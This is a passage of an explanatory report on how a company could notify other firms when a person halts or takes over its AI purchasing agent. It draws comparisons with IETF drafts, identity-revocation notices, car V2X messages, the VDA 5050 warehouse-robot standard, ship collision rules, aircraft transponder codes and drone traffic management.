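The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to it, but an individual draft carries no IETF endorsement. Drafts expire after about six months unless their authors renew them, and even current drafts are only works in progress.

The CHEQ draft, which has expired, would let a person confirm an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The Human Escalation Mechanism draft, which reached version 07 in September 2026, concerns how an agent passes a decision to a person. Both are about bringing a decision to a human, but an override signal has to report a human's decision to companies that had no part in it.

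A July 2026 problem statement on observability, intervention and control reports that there is no standard external interface for intervening in an agent. Such an interface would mainly carry stop commands to the agent, but its absence also makes override signals harder to build. If every product stops agents and records those stops in its own way, developers must write separate software for each product to detect a halt before they can report it.

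*Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), an individual draft from August, argues that handling human involvement through a single task state obscures who is responsible, what they answered and where the boundaries of privacy lie. That one state would have to cover people replying late or more than once, correcting an earlier answer, delegating the work or becoming unreachable.

The objection is strong for the operator's own records, which may need to show exactly who decided what, but weaker for a notice to a supplier. The notice only has to show the sales agent whether the operator's agent is still acting and whether someone has taken its place, not who reviewed the order or what they discussed. A simple state could convey that. Even so, the draft gives a good reason to keep such a state separate from approval. A notice that a person is handling the task should not imply that this person has accepted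 the supplier's terms.

### Keeping control when one agent replaces another

An operator can send an accurate notice only if its own records survive the override. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) proposes a Host Governance Contract to preserve those records when an organisation replaces one provider's agent with another's. The contract separates the runtime, which plans the work, from the host, which enforces the organisation's rules and keeps the authoritative record, so the organisation can change the runtime and keep the host.

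Majid illustrates the design with a purchase order. A manager approves an order, the agent changes the delivery address, and the host requires a new approval because the first applied only to the original order. The host sends the revised order, but the connection fails before a result comes back. The organisation then switches to another provider's agent.

The new agent proposes another order for the same goods. The host blocks this order, even though it has a new identifier, because the first may have gone through. The host keeps conflicting work on hold until it has evidence of what happened. A search of the purchasing system finds the first order, and the host discards the duplicate. The host must also prevent the old agent from starting any more orders before the new one can send its own.

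A human takeover needs much the same protection. If an employee replaces the purchasing agent while an order is in doubt, the employee could easily send a duplicate, and the agent might send another message if part of it is still running. HGC does not define a separate procedure for human takeovers, but its records would show the employee which actions the agent had sent and which outcomes remained unknown.

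The proposal also makes distinctions that A2A's "canceled" does not. The host must treat stopping new work, revoking authority, pausing or cancelling current work, and replacing the agent as separate operations. For each, it must define what happens to actions that are waiting, approved or already under way. When it records the decision behind an action, it must distinguish a human decision from a fixed policy or an automated review.

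These rules would help an operator write a truthful override signal, but HGC does not include a way to send one to counterparties. It covers one organisation's relationship with its agents and leaves coordinating holds between hosts for later work. The buyer's host could block a second order without telling the supplier that the first was in doubt. HGC is also still a design. Majid argues briefly for its safety properties and proposes 13 tests, but reports no implementation.

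### Reporting a revoked login

The Shared Signals Framework from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, already lets companies send each other notices. For example, a company that ends an employee's login session because a laptop was stolen can notify other services the employee uses. One of the framework's event formats has an optional field to show whether an administrator, the user, a policy or an automated system started the change. The receiving company decides how to respond, so the notice does not work as a stop command.

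This is much closer to an override signal than a cancellation in A2A or MCP is, but the framework was designed around accounts, sessions and devices. An employee can halt the purchasing agent without revoking its login, and one who takes over through the agent's account needs that login to stay valid, so there would be no revoked session to report in either case.

Revocation can also happen without an override, such as when a company replaces an old password. A supplier that learned only that the purchasing agent's session had ended would know to refuse further messages from that session, but not whether a person was now handling the order for 90 units. For the supplier to know that, a notice between agents would have to identify the affected task as well as the login.

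## How do road vehicles and warehouse robots show that a person has taken over?

VDA 5050, an industry standard for warehouse robots, defines statuses that show when a person has taken control, and robots from different manufacturers can share them. Road vehicles have only parts of such a system: radio messages that may indirectly indicate who is driving, and coloured lamps that turn off when a person takes over driving.

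### What cars broadcast

V2X is the collective name for radio messages that road vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. Europe's basic V2X message is the cooperative awareness message, and the US counterpart is the basic safety message. Both report a vehicle's position and movement. The current European definition is *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The US message is part of the message set in *J2735* (2024), from SAE, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry.

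Every European message contains the sender's identifier, type and position, along with fast-changing data about its motion. A moving car adds slower-changing details, such as which lights are on, about twice a second.

A car sends between one and ten of these messages a second. It sends a new one when, since the last message, its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, it has moved more than 4 metres, or its speed has changed by more than half a metre per second. Otherwise, it sends one after a second. A car cruising at 50 km/h covers 4 metres in about 0.29 seconds, so it sends roughly three messages a second, while a car waiting at a red light sends one. When the radio channel is crowded, cars must wait longer between messages.

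A change of driver does not itself trigger a message. If a person takes over from the software and holds the same course and speed, the next message goes out on the usual schedule. The delay is at most a second, so whether the message shows who is driving matters more than the delay.

Two optional parts of ETSI's vehicle messages may help show whether a person has taken over. A "vehicle movement control" block, added in the February 2025 version, reports the position of the brake and accelerator pedals and which mechanisms are controlling the vehicle's movement, such as an automated or assisted parking system. The recommended sending interval is half a second. A separate field, defined in ETSI's data dictionary and sent with the fast-changing data, shows what currently controls the vehicle's forward movement, such as a pedal or cruise control.

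A receiver could try to work out from this who is driving. A pressed accelerator suggests a person in the seat, and an engaged parking system suggests software. But a driver can press the brake while an assistance system steers, and the specification does not mention remote operators. Both the field and the block are optional, so some cars may send neither.

The Florida Department of Transportation's *automated vehicle control status* describes a data flow for automated lanes in which a connected vehicle would explicitly report its current mode and operational status. These reports would support checking in and out of the lane and coordinated manoeuvres inside it. The data flow is an entry in a planning architecture, so it shows what engineers think such a lane would need rather than how a working road operates.

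V2X messages are the clearest existing case of open broadcast. Under ETSI's specifications, a car sends to every station in direct radio range, and a receiver must not pass the message on. The sender needs no address list, because any car close enough to receive the message is also close enough to be affected by what the sender does. Proximity does not identify the affected parties in the invented purchase, where the supplier and the haulier may both be hundreds of kilometres from the buyer and thousands of unrelated companies are just as easy to reach online.

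### Reporting a state, a plan or a request

SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), known as J3216, defines terms for communication between machines that helps an automated vehicle drive. Vehicles may use this communication to share their state or intentions, or to seek agreement on a plan. J3216 does not prescribe a radio protocol.

The first of these is "status-sharing", which FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines using the 2021 edition of J3216. The sender shares information about itself and the traffic it perceives, which others may use if they wish. The sender need not be able to use such information itself, so an ordinary car with a human driver can take part, as can a pedestrian with a suitable device. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* gives short phrases for two of the other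 classes. The last column below applies all three to the halted purchasing agent.

| Class | In short | On the road | From the buyer to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see" | A car reports its own speed and that of the car in front | "A person has halted our purchasing agent" |
| Intent-sharing | "What I plan to do" | A car shares its planned path | "We will confirm or decline by three o'clock" |
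| Agreement-seeking | "What I want you to do" | Two cars coordinate a merge | "Please keep the 90 units for us until then" |

An override signal belongs in the first row. The buyer's system can send that message automatically, but somebody at the buyer has to decide on the other two, which may well be more useful to the supplier. An employee who has just pressed stop may not yet know whether the order will go ahead.

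SAE adds that J3216 should not be taken to mean that automated driving needs this kind of cooperation to be safe. A car that receives no messages still has its cameras and other sensors. The supplier's sales agent has no equivalent way to observe the buyer, so a status report is more useful to it than to a car.

### Lamps that mark automated driving

Most people on a road have no V2X receiver, so some carmakers want a visible signal as well. SAE's recommended practice J3134 proposes turquoise exterior lamps that light up while an automated system is driving. Jurisdictions have approved these lamps separately. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California would allow them on its test cars for two years and that Nevada would allow them on its production cars from the 2026 model year.

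The turquoise lamp that signals automated driving turns off when a person takes over, so the absence of a light signals the override. Another driver who sees no turquoise light cannot tell whether a person has just taken over or the car never had the lamps. If a lamp signaled human control instead, nearly every car on the road would need one.

Whether such labels change how people behave is a separate question. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the car seemed to drive itself, and studied 67 people who met it at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People noticed that the car seemed to have no driver but generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. The study was a proof of concept and did not test lamps, but it suggests that pedestrians rely heavily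 on how a car moves.

### How a fleet controller directs warehouse robots

Warehouse robots come closer to what agents would need, because under their standard, VDA 5050, they report human control in a coded field that software can act on. The current version, 3.0.0, is titled *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). The German car industry association (VDA) wrote it with the machinery makers' association VDMA, and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology leads the technical work. The standard is voluntary and, according to VDA's release announcement, is meant to let a single control system run robots from different manufacturers.

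That control system, called fleet control, assigns transport orders, directs traffic and resolves blockages. Robots and fleet control exchange messages through a broker, a server that passes each message to the programs subscribed to it.

An order is a route made of points and the paths between them, with actions such as picking up a load. Fleet control releases the route in stages. The robot may drive the released part, called the base, and must stop at its end unless fleet control has released more by then. The unreleased part, called the horizon, is only a plan, and fleet control may change it.

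Fleet control cannot change the base, the part of the route it has already released, because wireless messages can get lost. It must assume that the robot has already driven that part. If the robot loses its connection to the broker, it keeps going to the last released point. A firm promise between two companies is similar, because the other side may have acted on it before a correction arrives.

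A robot needs separate permission to enter a "release" zone, such as a narrow crossing, and must first add a request to its state message. Fleet control can grant, queue or reject the request, and it can later revoke the permission. A permission can have an expiry time. The request stays in the state message while the robot is inside the zone, and the robot removes it on leaving.

### What changes when a person steps in

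Each state message includes the robot's operating mode. In AUTOMATIC mode, fleet control has full control. In SEMIAUTOMATIC mode, a person sets the speed, but the robot steers itself and fleet control remains in charge of the order. The INTERVENED and MANUAL modes correspond to a takeover. In both, a person can use the robot's own controls to steer it, set its speed and work its lifting gear.

| | AUTOMATIC | INTERVENED | MANUAL |
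|---|---|---|---|
| Is fleet control in control? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens to the current order? | The robot carries it out | The robot keeps it for later | The robot clears it |
| May fleet control send orders? | Yes | Yes, for the robot to carry out afterwards | No |
| May it send immediate commands? | Yes | Only a cancellation | No |
| What happens to zone permissions? | They stay in force | The robot removes them | The robot removes them |
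| What follows on return to AUTOMATIC? | | The robot continues the order | The robot waits for a new order |

INTERVENED suits a brief correction after which the robot resumes its job, much like the short interventions that Guo and colleagues recorded in web tasks. MANUAL suits a takeover that ends the job. Fleet control also has no control over the robot in three other modes, which cover starting up, servicing and teaching it.

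The mode only reports the robot's status, but the standard attaches duties to it. Once a robot reports MANUAL, fleet control must not send it orders or actions. If an order arrives anyway, the robot rejects it and reports that it is unavailable. A2A has no such rule. A buyer can write to a supplier that a person has paused the buyer's agent, but the protocol doesn't specify what the supplier's software should then not do.

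The mode does not show who the person is or why they stepped in. Fleet control can do its job without this information, which supports the idea that an override signal can be short. The mode also does not show how long the person expects to need, though that would probably help fleet control.

A separate field, "paused", shows a halt without a takeover. Fleet control can pause a robot by command, and many robots also have a pause button. Either way, the robot stops driving but keeps its order. The field doesn't show who paused the robot. On some sites, fleet control can also restart a robot that somebody stopped with the button. In an AI agent, the same design would let software undo a person's halt, so an operator copying it would have to decide who may lift a halt.

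Under the rule on zones, the disappearance of a zone permission from the state message normally means that the robot has left the zone. But a robot that switches to INTERVENED also removes the permission, even if it is standing in the middle of the crossing. Fleet control must therefore check the mode as well, or it could send a second robot into the first. Under VDA's rules, fleet control can keep tracking the robot's position and use it to decide whether others may enter. The haulier in the purchase could similarly mistake a notice that the purchasing agent has stopped for a cancellation of the lorry, although the halt does not change the booking.

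### One takeover from start to resumption

This invented example follows the rules of VDA 5050. A robot is carrying a pallet to packing bench 4 through a crossing that is a release zone. Fleet control has released the route up to the other side of the crossing, but the last stretch to the bench is still only planned.

| Time | On the floor | Robot's report | Fleet control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The robot enters the crossing | AUTOMATIC, order active, permission granted | Keeps other robots out |
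| 10:00:12 | A worker sees the pallet slipping and takes the controls | INTERVENED, order kept, permission removed | Stops commanding the robot; keeps the crossing closed because the robot is still in it |
| 10:00:40 | Bench 4 becomes busy | Confirms the new route | Changes the planned last stretch to lead to bench 5 |
| 10:01:05 | The worker backs the robot out of the crossing and straightens the load | INTERVENED, new position | Lets a second robot cross |
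| 10:01:30 | The worker hands the robot back | AUTOMATIC, same order, new request for the crossing | Queues the request |
| 10:01:45 | The second robot leaves the crossing | Permission granted | Grants the request |
| 10:02:20 | The robot reaches bench 5 | Order finished | Assigns another job |

The robot does not regain its original permission to use the crossing when the worker returns control. Fleet control has meanwhile let another robot use the crossing, so the first robot has to request access again. Similarly, a purchasing agent that resumes after an hour's halt may still have its instructions, but if the supplier's offer has expired, it cannot assume that the 90 units are still available.

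Fleet control also keeps planning while the worker is operating the robot. It changes the destination during the takeover, and the robot holds the change until it is back in AUTOMATIC mode. The sales agent could similarly send a revised price during a halt if the buyer's system could store it.

If the worker instead moves the robot somewhere from which it cannot continue, the robot switches itself from INTERVENED to MANUAL and clears the order. It reports any cancelled action as failed but keeps the order's number so that fleet control can identify which job ended. Once the robot is back in AUTOMATIC mode, fleet control has to send a new order.

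### Late, lost and missing reports

The robot sends a state message when its mode changes and after many other events, including a pause or the arrival of an order. It must also send one at least every 30 seconds, even if nothing changes. The broker delivers state messages on a best-effort basis, so one can be lost without anyone noticing. If the message reporting INTERVENED is lost, the next one repeats the mode within 30 seconds. A notice that an agent's harness sends only once would have no such backup.

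Thirty seconds between updates is a long time on a warehouse floor, but VDA 5050 is not a safety standard and leaves safety requirements to others. A supplier with an offer open until five o'clock would not need updates nearly that often.

A robot must not report MANUAL while any action from its order is still running, and some actions cannot be cancelled, so the report can arrive late. If a person switches the robot to manual control while it is lowering a pallet, which takes 20 seconds, fleet control receives the MANUAL report only when the lowering ends. The report then reliably shows that none of the order's actions are still running. An operator halting an AI agent would face the same choice between a quick notice that a person has stepped in and a later one confirming that everything has stopped. *The Law of Stop* suggests that this confirmation could take a while, since tool calls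 the agent has already issued may continue.

A robot that loses its network connection cannot report anything, so VDA 5050 uses a feature called the last will. When the robot connects, it leaves a message with the status CONNECTION_BROKEN, which the broker publishes if the robot disconnects unexpectedly. A robot reports OFFLINE before disconnecting on purpose and ONLINE when it returns. The broker stores the latest of these messages so that programs that subscribe later still receive it.

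Fleet control can thus tell a takeover from a deliberate disconnection or a lost connection, whereas a supplier waiting for a silent purchasing agent cannot. The last-will message also shows how a third party can announce, without the machine's help, that the machine has stopped communicating. This works only because the broker is a separate server that exchanges regular signals with every robot, and two companies whose agents connect directly have no such server. The message also would not reveal an override that leaves the connection open, as can happen when the buyer's server keeps acknowledging messages.

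VDA 5050 separates these coded reports from free text. A robot can send extra information worded by its manufacturer, but fleet control may use it only for display and debugging, not for making decisions. AG2's "operator override" note on an A2A cancellation is closer to this free text than to an operating mode.

### Robots that inform each other

A second warehouse standard, from the US robotics organisation MassRobotics, has a different structure. MassRobotics published the first version in May 2021, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week*. The standard aims to let organisations deploy mobile robots from several vendors and have them work together in the same space (MassRobotics, 2022).

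Under this standard, robots share information with other vendors' robots. MassRobotics lists location, speed, direction, health, and whether a robot has a task or is available. Vendors do not have to share their maps, which they may regard as trade secrets. People on the floor can supply similar information.

This is closer to the position of rival agents, because a robot that receives such a report decides for itself how to respond. If another vendor's robot is unavailable, the receiving robot can take a different aisle without knowing whether the cause is a person, a flat battery or a fault. Similarly, a supplier can let an offer expire without knowing why the buyer has stopped responding.

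The cause matters more when the receiver can choose between waiting and giving up. A person who has taken over a robot may free the aisle within a minute, while a robot with a broken wheel may block it until a technician arrives. VDA 5050 distinguishes these cases by reporting modes and errors in separate fields. A standard for agents that reported only "available" and "unavailable" would be simpler and reveal less, but it would be little help to a supplier deciding whether to hold 90 units for another hour.

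### One controller with authority over every robot

VDA 5050 shows that competing manufacturers can agree on a few coded statuses for human control. *What is the VDA 5050?*, from IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads its development, explains why they might want to. Customers avoid being tied to one supplier, and manufacturers can sell robots to sites that already use another company's.

The comparison is weaker on who receives the report, because a VDA 5050 robot sends its state to fleet control. In the invented example, fleet control received the report that a person had taken over the first robot, worked out how this affected the other robots, and sent them instructions they had to follow. The second robot at the crossing was not told about the takeover and only had to wait for permission to enter.

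No program has that position among the buyer, the supplier and the haulier. If the buyer's system reported that its purchasing agent was in an "intervened" mode, nobody could order the sales agent to keep the units or the booking agent to keep the lorry. Each company would have to decide for itself what to do, and their decisions might conflict. For example, the supplier might wait while the haulier released the lorry.

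The warehouse also has a single operator, whose staff configure each robot and fleet control by hand in advance so that a given zone or order number refers to the same thing in both. The standard leaves protection against intruders to whoever runs the broker, and it does not specify how operators, manufacturers and integrators should divide responsibility. The company in charge of a single site can settle these matters itself, but rival companies would have to negotiate them.

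The precedent therefore fits best inside one company. A buyer that runs purchasing, payment and scheduling agents from three developers could have them all report their modes to a common controller. If an employee halted the purchasing agent, the controller could hold back a payment that depended on the order. The controller would also be a natural place to keep the list of outside companies waiting for an answer. Notifying those companies would still require a message format that the supplier and the haulier had agreed to accept.

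## How do ships and aircraft show that normal control has been lost or changed?

Each ship on the open sea has its own master, with no equivalent of a warehouse's fleet control. Ships avoid each other by following shared rules and reading each other's signals. The buyer, the supplier and the haulier are in a similar position. Most airliners have a controller, but drones from rival companies have begun to share airspace by exchanging flight plans directly.

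### A ship that cannot get out of the way

The current international collision regulations, or COLREGs, date from 1972. They define a vessel as "not under command" if "through some exceptional circumstance" it cannot manoeuvre as the rules require and so cannot keep out of another vessel's way (NOAA, 2022). A failed engine or a jammed rudder would qualify.

Whether a ship is "not under command" depends on what the ship can do, not on whether anyone is in charge of it. A fully crewed ship with a jammed rudder has this status, but an empty ship that its software is steering normally does not.

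At night the ship shows two red lights, one above the other, and by day it hoists two balls in the same arrangement. If it is moving through the water, it also shows its sidelights and stern light, as Nautical Know How's *Rule 27* sets out. In fog it sounds one long blast and two short ones at least every two minutes. Fishing boats, sailing vessels and several other types use the same sound signal, so it is less specific than the lights.

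Rule 18 requires ships under power or sail to keep out of the way of a ship that signals it has lost control, and fishing vessels must do so as far as possible. This can reverse the normal order. When two powered ships are crossing, the one that has the other on its right must normally give way, so a tanker with a container ship crossing from its left keeps its course and expects the container ship to turn. If the container ship then shows two red lights, the tanker must give way, and its crew does not need to know what has broken.

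The signal gives only a broad indication of the cause. Vessels whose work prevents them from turning freely, such as cable layers, have a separate status, "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", and show a white light between two red ones. Crews can report either condition without calling for help, because the rules provide separate distress signals.

The duty in Rule 18 also covers only vessels in sight of one another. The U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center lists it in that part of the rules, and another rule governs fog. MarineLink's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) notes that US courts have accepted only observation by the human eye as "in sight". It is unclear whether a camera on an unmanned ship would count, so Rule 18 might not apply even when the ship's software detects the two red lights.

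Because the signal makes others give way, crews have a reason to misuse it. Seafarers sometimes complain about ships that show the two red lights while drifting with a working engine. An override signal that obliged a supplier to keep its offer open would similarly tempt buyers to misuse it.

### The same status by radio

Large ships also carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed to nearby ships and shore stations. Its messages include a navigational status, a number from 0 to 15. For example, 0 means under way using the engine, 1 means at anchor, 2 means not under command and 3 means restricted in ability to manoeuvre. Several numbers have no assigned meaning yet, and 15 means the status is undefined.

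AIS updates position and speed automatically, but an officer has to enter the status by hand. IMO, the UN's shipping agency, suggests in its guidelines on AIS that crews change the status when they change the lights or shapes. If they forget, the ship may keep broadcasting "under way using engine" while showing two red lights on its mast. The simpler AIS units on many small boats do not send a status.

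An operator could avoid this problem by having the harness send the override signal when someone presses stop. A person would still have to report anything the harness could not detect, such as an employee quietly continuing the negotiation by email.

### What the code for autonomous ships requires

Neither the lights nor the AIS status shows whether a person or software is steering. IMO had a chance to add such a signal when it wrote its first code for autonomous ships. IMO (2026) announced the code's adoption in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for at least two years. According to *Enabling the Future of Autonomous Shipping*, a binding version is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

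IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* applies to cargo ships with functions that software or people elsewhere can operate. It treats each function separately, so software might avoid collisions while a person on shore plans the route. The mode of operation describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated, and whether anyone is on board. The mode may change during a voyage, and the ship's documents should set out the procedures and criteria for changing it. They should also identify who or what performs each function, who or what supervises it, and where they are.

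A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode. The master may work on shore if nobody is on board, and a voyage may have more than one master, but only one at a time. The code defines an override as taking over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation, so a person can override either software or another person. The controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to take effect immediately.

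Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, works from an advanced draft and finds a tension between this required oversight and the definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention. The tension would also complicate any signal for "autonomous mode", because if a person must always be ready to step in, its designers would have to decide how much intervention ends that mode.

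The code also plans for trouble in stages:

- In a degraded state, a system has left the conditions it was designed for or has partly failed, but the ship as a whole can still operate within its approved limits.
- In a fallback state, the ship can no longer stay within those limits and follows a response planned and tested in advance. That response should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. A lost connection to shore can trigger it.
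- If even the fallback state fails to contain the problem, the operator activates a contingency plan.

A ship entering a fallback state should be able to notify its crew and remote operators. After control moves from one place to another, both the ship and the remote centre should clearly show which location now has control. The code does not require anyone to tell nearby ships or traffic services about either change.

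Some provisions come close to requiring ships to report a change of mode, but they only require ships to be able to communicate. Remote operators should be able to exchange timely information with third parties, including traffic services, ports and pilots. Relevant third parties should have a way to judge the urgency of alerts. After a security incident, the ship's systems should provide enough information to protect other ships.

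The omission is defensible. The code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones and requires them to follow the COLREGs. If a ship gives way correctly in every mode, the tanker's crew can predict its movements without knowing who is steering. If the ship loses the ability to manoeuvre, the existing "not under command" signal applies. The omission is harder to defend when a ship in a fallback state can still manoeuvre but behaves unusually, perhaps by slowing down and circling, because the two red lights would then be wrong.

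### Knowing whom to call

Nearby ships may also need to talk to whoever is in control. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that conventional crews quickly coordinate avoiding action by radio, flares or sirens, while remote operators often decide without contacting nearby vessels. It recommends that ships exchange planned routes and intended deviations over a digital radio system. Knowing a ship's intentions may be more useful to its neighbours than knowing its mode.

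The shore-based vessel traffic services (VTS) that monitor and manage ships in busy waters have asked for something closer to an override signal. IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), a draft guideline from the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, recommends that these services know in real time who commands each ship and how to reach them. It also recommends that their software be able to display each ship's "command status", such as whether a conventional master or a remote centre is in command.

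The draft also notes that ships may lose information they used to overhear when communication moves from voice to data. On a shared radio channel, every ship can hear both sides of each exchange with the traffic service, but digital messages may reach only their addressee. Similarly, when a buyer's agent deals with a supplier and a haulier in separate A2A tasks, neither of them sees the other's exchange with the buyer. But overhearing is an unreliable substitute for a notice, as the shared frequency at Überlingen showed.

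IALA's council did not approve the draft. According to IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025), council members wanted one combined guideline instead of one from each committee, though nobody objected to the content. The committee suspended its work on autonomous ships until IALA could agree on an overall recommendation, but began writing more general guidance on how traffic services and ships should interact.

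### Special lights for autonomous ships

MarineLink's article proposes a more public signal. The proposal would amend the COLREGs to give autonomous ships their own lights, shapes and sounds, and add a new AIS designation for autonomous operation. Some seafarers would probably welcome this, since Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, surveyed licensed deck officers and concluded that autonomous ships should be identifiable.

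The legal route is slow because changes to the COLREGs require a formal amendment, and MarineLink doubts that IMO could use "equivalences" to avoid one. IMO's review of the rules identified lights, shapes and sound signals as a possible gap but recommended keeping as much of the present text as possible. Hannaford and colleagues report that some experts think autonomous ships should simply follow the existing rules.

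A light for autonomous operation also raises practical objections. A single light cannot show which functions are autonomous, although the code allows a different mode for each. Other crews might push in front of a ship if they know its software always gives way. The light would also show a human takeover only by going out, as the turquoise lamps on cars do, and a distant crew could easily miss that.

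### Emergency codes in aircraft

An aircraft's transponder answers radar signals from the ground with a four-digit code, which normally helps the controller identify the flight. Three codes have fixed meanings worldwide. Pilots set 7500 for unlawful interference such as a hijacking, 7600 for radio failure and 7700 for any other emergency. The controller's screen highlights all three.

Code 7600 works well because the pilot and the controller already know what should happen next. Under US rules, a pilot who loses radio contact in clear weather stays in clear weather and lands as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot follows the last route the controller assigned. If none was assigned, the pilot follows the route the controller said to expect, or else the one in the flight plan. The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that part of the route,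 and any the controller said to expect. The controller can then keep other aircraft clear of that path without further contact with the pilot.

Code 7700 conveys much less. The controller gives the aircraft priority but has to ask what is wrong and what the crew needs. Code 7500 identifies the cause as a hijacking, because that calls for a different response, including care over what the controller says on the radio. Setting it by mistake has caused false hijack alarms.

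None of the three codes signals that a pilot has switched off the autopilot. Pilots do that on most flights without announcing it, because the aircraft is still following the same clearance. But they must report when they depart from the clearance to follow an instruction from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. After that report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports being clear of the conflict.

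### Drones that lose their control link

A drone's pilot is on the ground, so a radio failure can leave the pilot unable to control it. Operators therefore program a response in advance, such as returning to the launch point, circling at a set place in case the link recovers, or landing.

In the United States, a drone with a transponder can transmit code 7400 to show that it has lost its control link. Controllers then look up the lost-link procedure agreed for that drone and coordinate with others so that the drone can carry it out. If the drone departs from the procedure, they treat this as an emergency. The drone can send the code itself because its onboard computer is still running, unlike a halted AI agent.

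Most small drones do not use transponders. In the US, many instead broadcast Remote ID, a radio message that people nearby can receive on a phone. Drones with built-in Remote ID send their identity, position, speed, control station location and emergency status at least once a second. Add-on modules for older drones do not have to include the emergency status.

ASTM F3411, a widely used technical standard for Remote ID, allows only a few values for operational status: undeclared, on the ground, airborne, emergency, and failure of the Remote ID system itself. "Emergency" could mean either a lost link or a failing motor. Remote ID is an open broadcast, and most people who receive it have no defined duty to respond. A bystander might move away or call the police, and another drone might not carry a receiver.

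### How rival drone operators share a change of plan

Drone traffic management resembles the purchase more closely than the other systems described so far. Delivery drones fly low, often beyond their pilots' sight and without instructions from a controller. Each operator uses a traffic service, which may be its own software or another company's. Competing services must exchange enough information to keep their customers' drones apart. In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration authorised two rival delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas in this way.

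ASTM International, a standards body, published F3548 in 2021 so that such services could work together. A flight plan under F3548 consists of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The services coordinate a new plan as follows:

1. The operator's service asks a shared directory which other plans might overlap with the new one.
2. The directory replies with the name and web address of the service that manages each of those plans, but not the full details.
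3. The operator's service requests the details directly from those services and adjusts its own plan to avoid conflicts.
4. It registers the plan and quotes a version code for every overlapping plan, which proves that it has seen the latest details. If one of them has just changed, the directory refuses the registration and the service has to check again.
5. The directory lists the services that have subscribed to changes in that area, and the operator's service sends each of them the new plan.

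Every plan is in one of four states.

| State | Meaning | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The plan is in place but the flight has not begun | Activation, a change of plan or cancellation |
| Activated | The flight is using the plan | A normal end or one of the two states below |
| Nonconforming | The drone is temporarily outside its plan but should be able to return | Activated again, contingent or the end of the flight |
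| Contingent | The drone cannot be expected to return to its plan | Only the end of the flight |

If a gust pushes a delivery drone out of its block, its service changes the plan's state to "nonconforming" and notifies the subscribers. If the drone then loses a motor and has to land elsewhere, the service changes the state to "contingent" and adds new blocks showing where the drone may go. The directory doesn't require up-to-date version codes for these two states, because a drone that has already left its plan can't wait until every conflict is resolved.

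The services that receive the notice warn the drone operators they serve about any conflict. Those operators then decide whether to delay, reroute or land, because the service that sent the notice has no authority over their drones. An override signal between the buyer and the supplier would work the same way.

F3548 also limits what competing services learn about each other. A service receives notices only for the areas and times it has subscribed to, normally those of its own customers' flights. Other services can request a drone's live position while it is nonconforming or contingent, but not during a normal flight. If a contingent drone heads for a new area, the directory returns a new list of subscribers, so services subscribed to that area also receive a notice.

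This is addressed notice, but the sender does not need to keep its own list of who is affected, because the directory works that out from the overlap in space and time. To find the supplier and the haulier in the same way, a directory would need a register of their dealings with the buyer.

The notice does not include the reason for the change of state, so a lost link, a low battery and a pilot deliberately leaving the planned route all look the same. If a pilot takes manual control but stays inside the planned blocks, the state does not change.

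### Few states, known duties and little explanation

The established signals at sea and in the air are short, and most of them matter because receivers already know what to do.

| Signal | What it reports | Who receives it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not under command | The ship cannot manoeuvre as required | Ships in sight, or in AIS range | Vessels in sight keep out of the way |
| Code 7600 | The radio has failed | Air traffic control | Protect the path the pilot is expected to fly |
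| Code 7400 | The drone has lost its control link | Air traffic control | Let the drone carry out its planned procedure |
| Remote ID emergency | The drone has an emergency | Anyone nearby with a receiver | None defined for the public |
| Nonconforming or contingent | The drone has left its plan | Services subscribed to that area and time | Warn operators whose flights conflict |

These signals include a cause only where it changes how others should respond. A controller needs to distinguish a radio failure from a hijacking, but a tanker's crew would steer clear of another ship in the same way whether its rudder had jammed or its engine had failed. By the same test, the supplier in the purchase needs to know whether the buyer can still confirm the order, but not that an employee spotted a wrong part number.

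The signals also depend on rules agreed in advance. Two red lights would be useless without Rule 18, and code 7600 would be much less useful if every pilot improvised a route after losing the radio. If companies agreed on a "halted" message but not on how to respond to it, the message would be closer to the Remote ID emergency status.

These signals mean that a ship or aircraft cannot communicate, cannot manoeuvre or is no longer following its plan. A human takeover does not by itself trigger any of them. This supports announcing a halt, because a halted purchasing agent cannot confirm or withdraw the order. The case for announcing every takeover is weaker, because an employee who knows the deal and carries on with it is like a pilot who switches off the autopilot and keeps to the clearance.

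## What should an override signal say, who should get it, and what should they do?

An override signal can be very short, like the signals of ships and aircraft, if its receivers already know how to respond. The minimal signal below also includes VDA 5050's distinction between a paused robot and one that a person is driving. It is an invented example that no company or standards body has adopted or tested.

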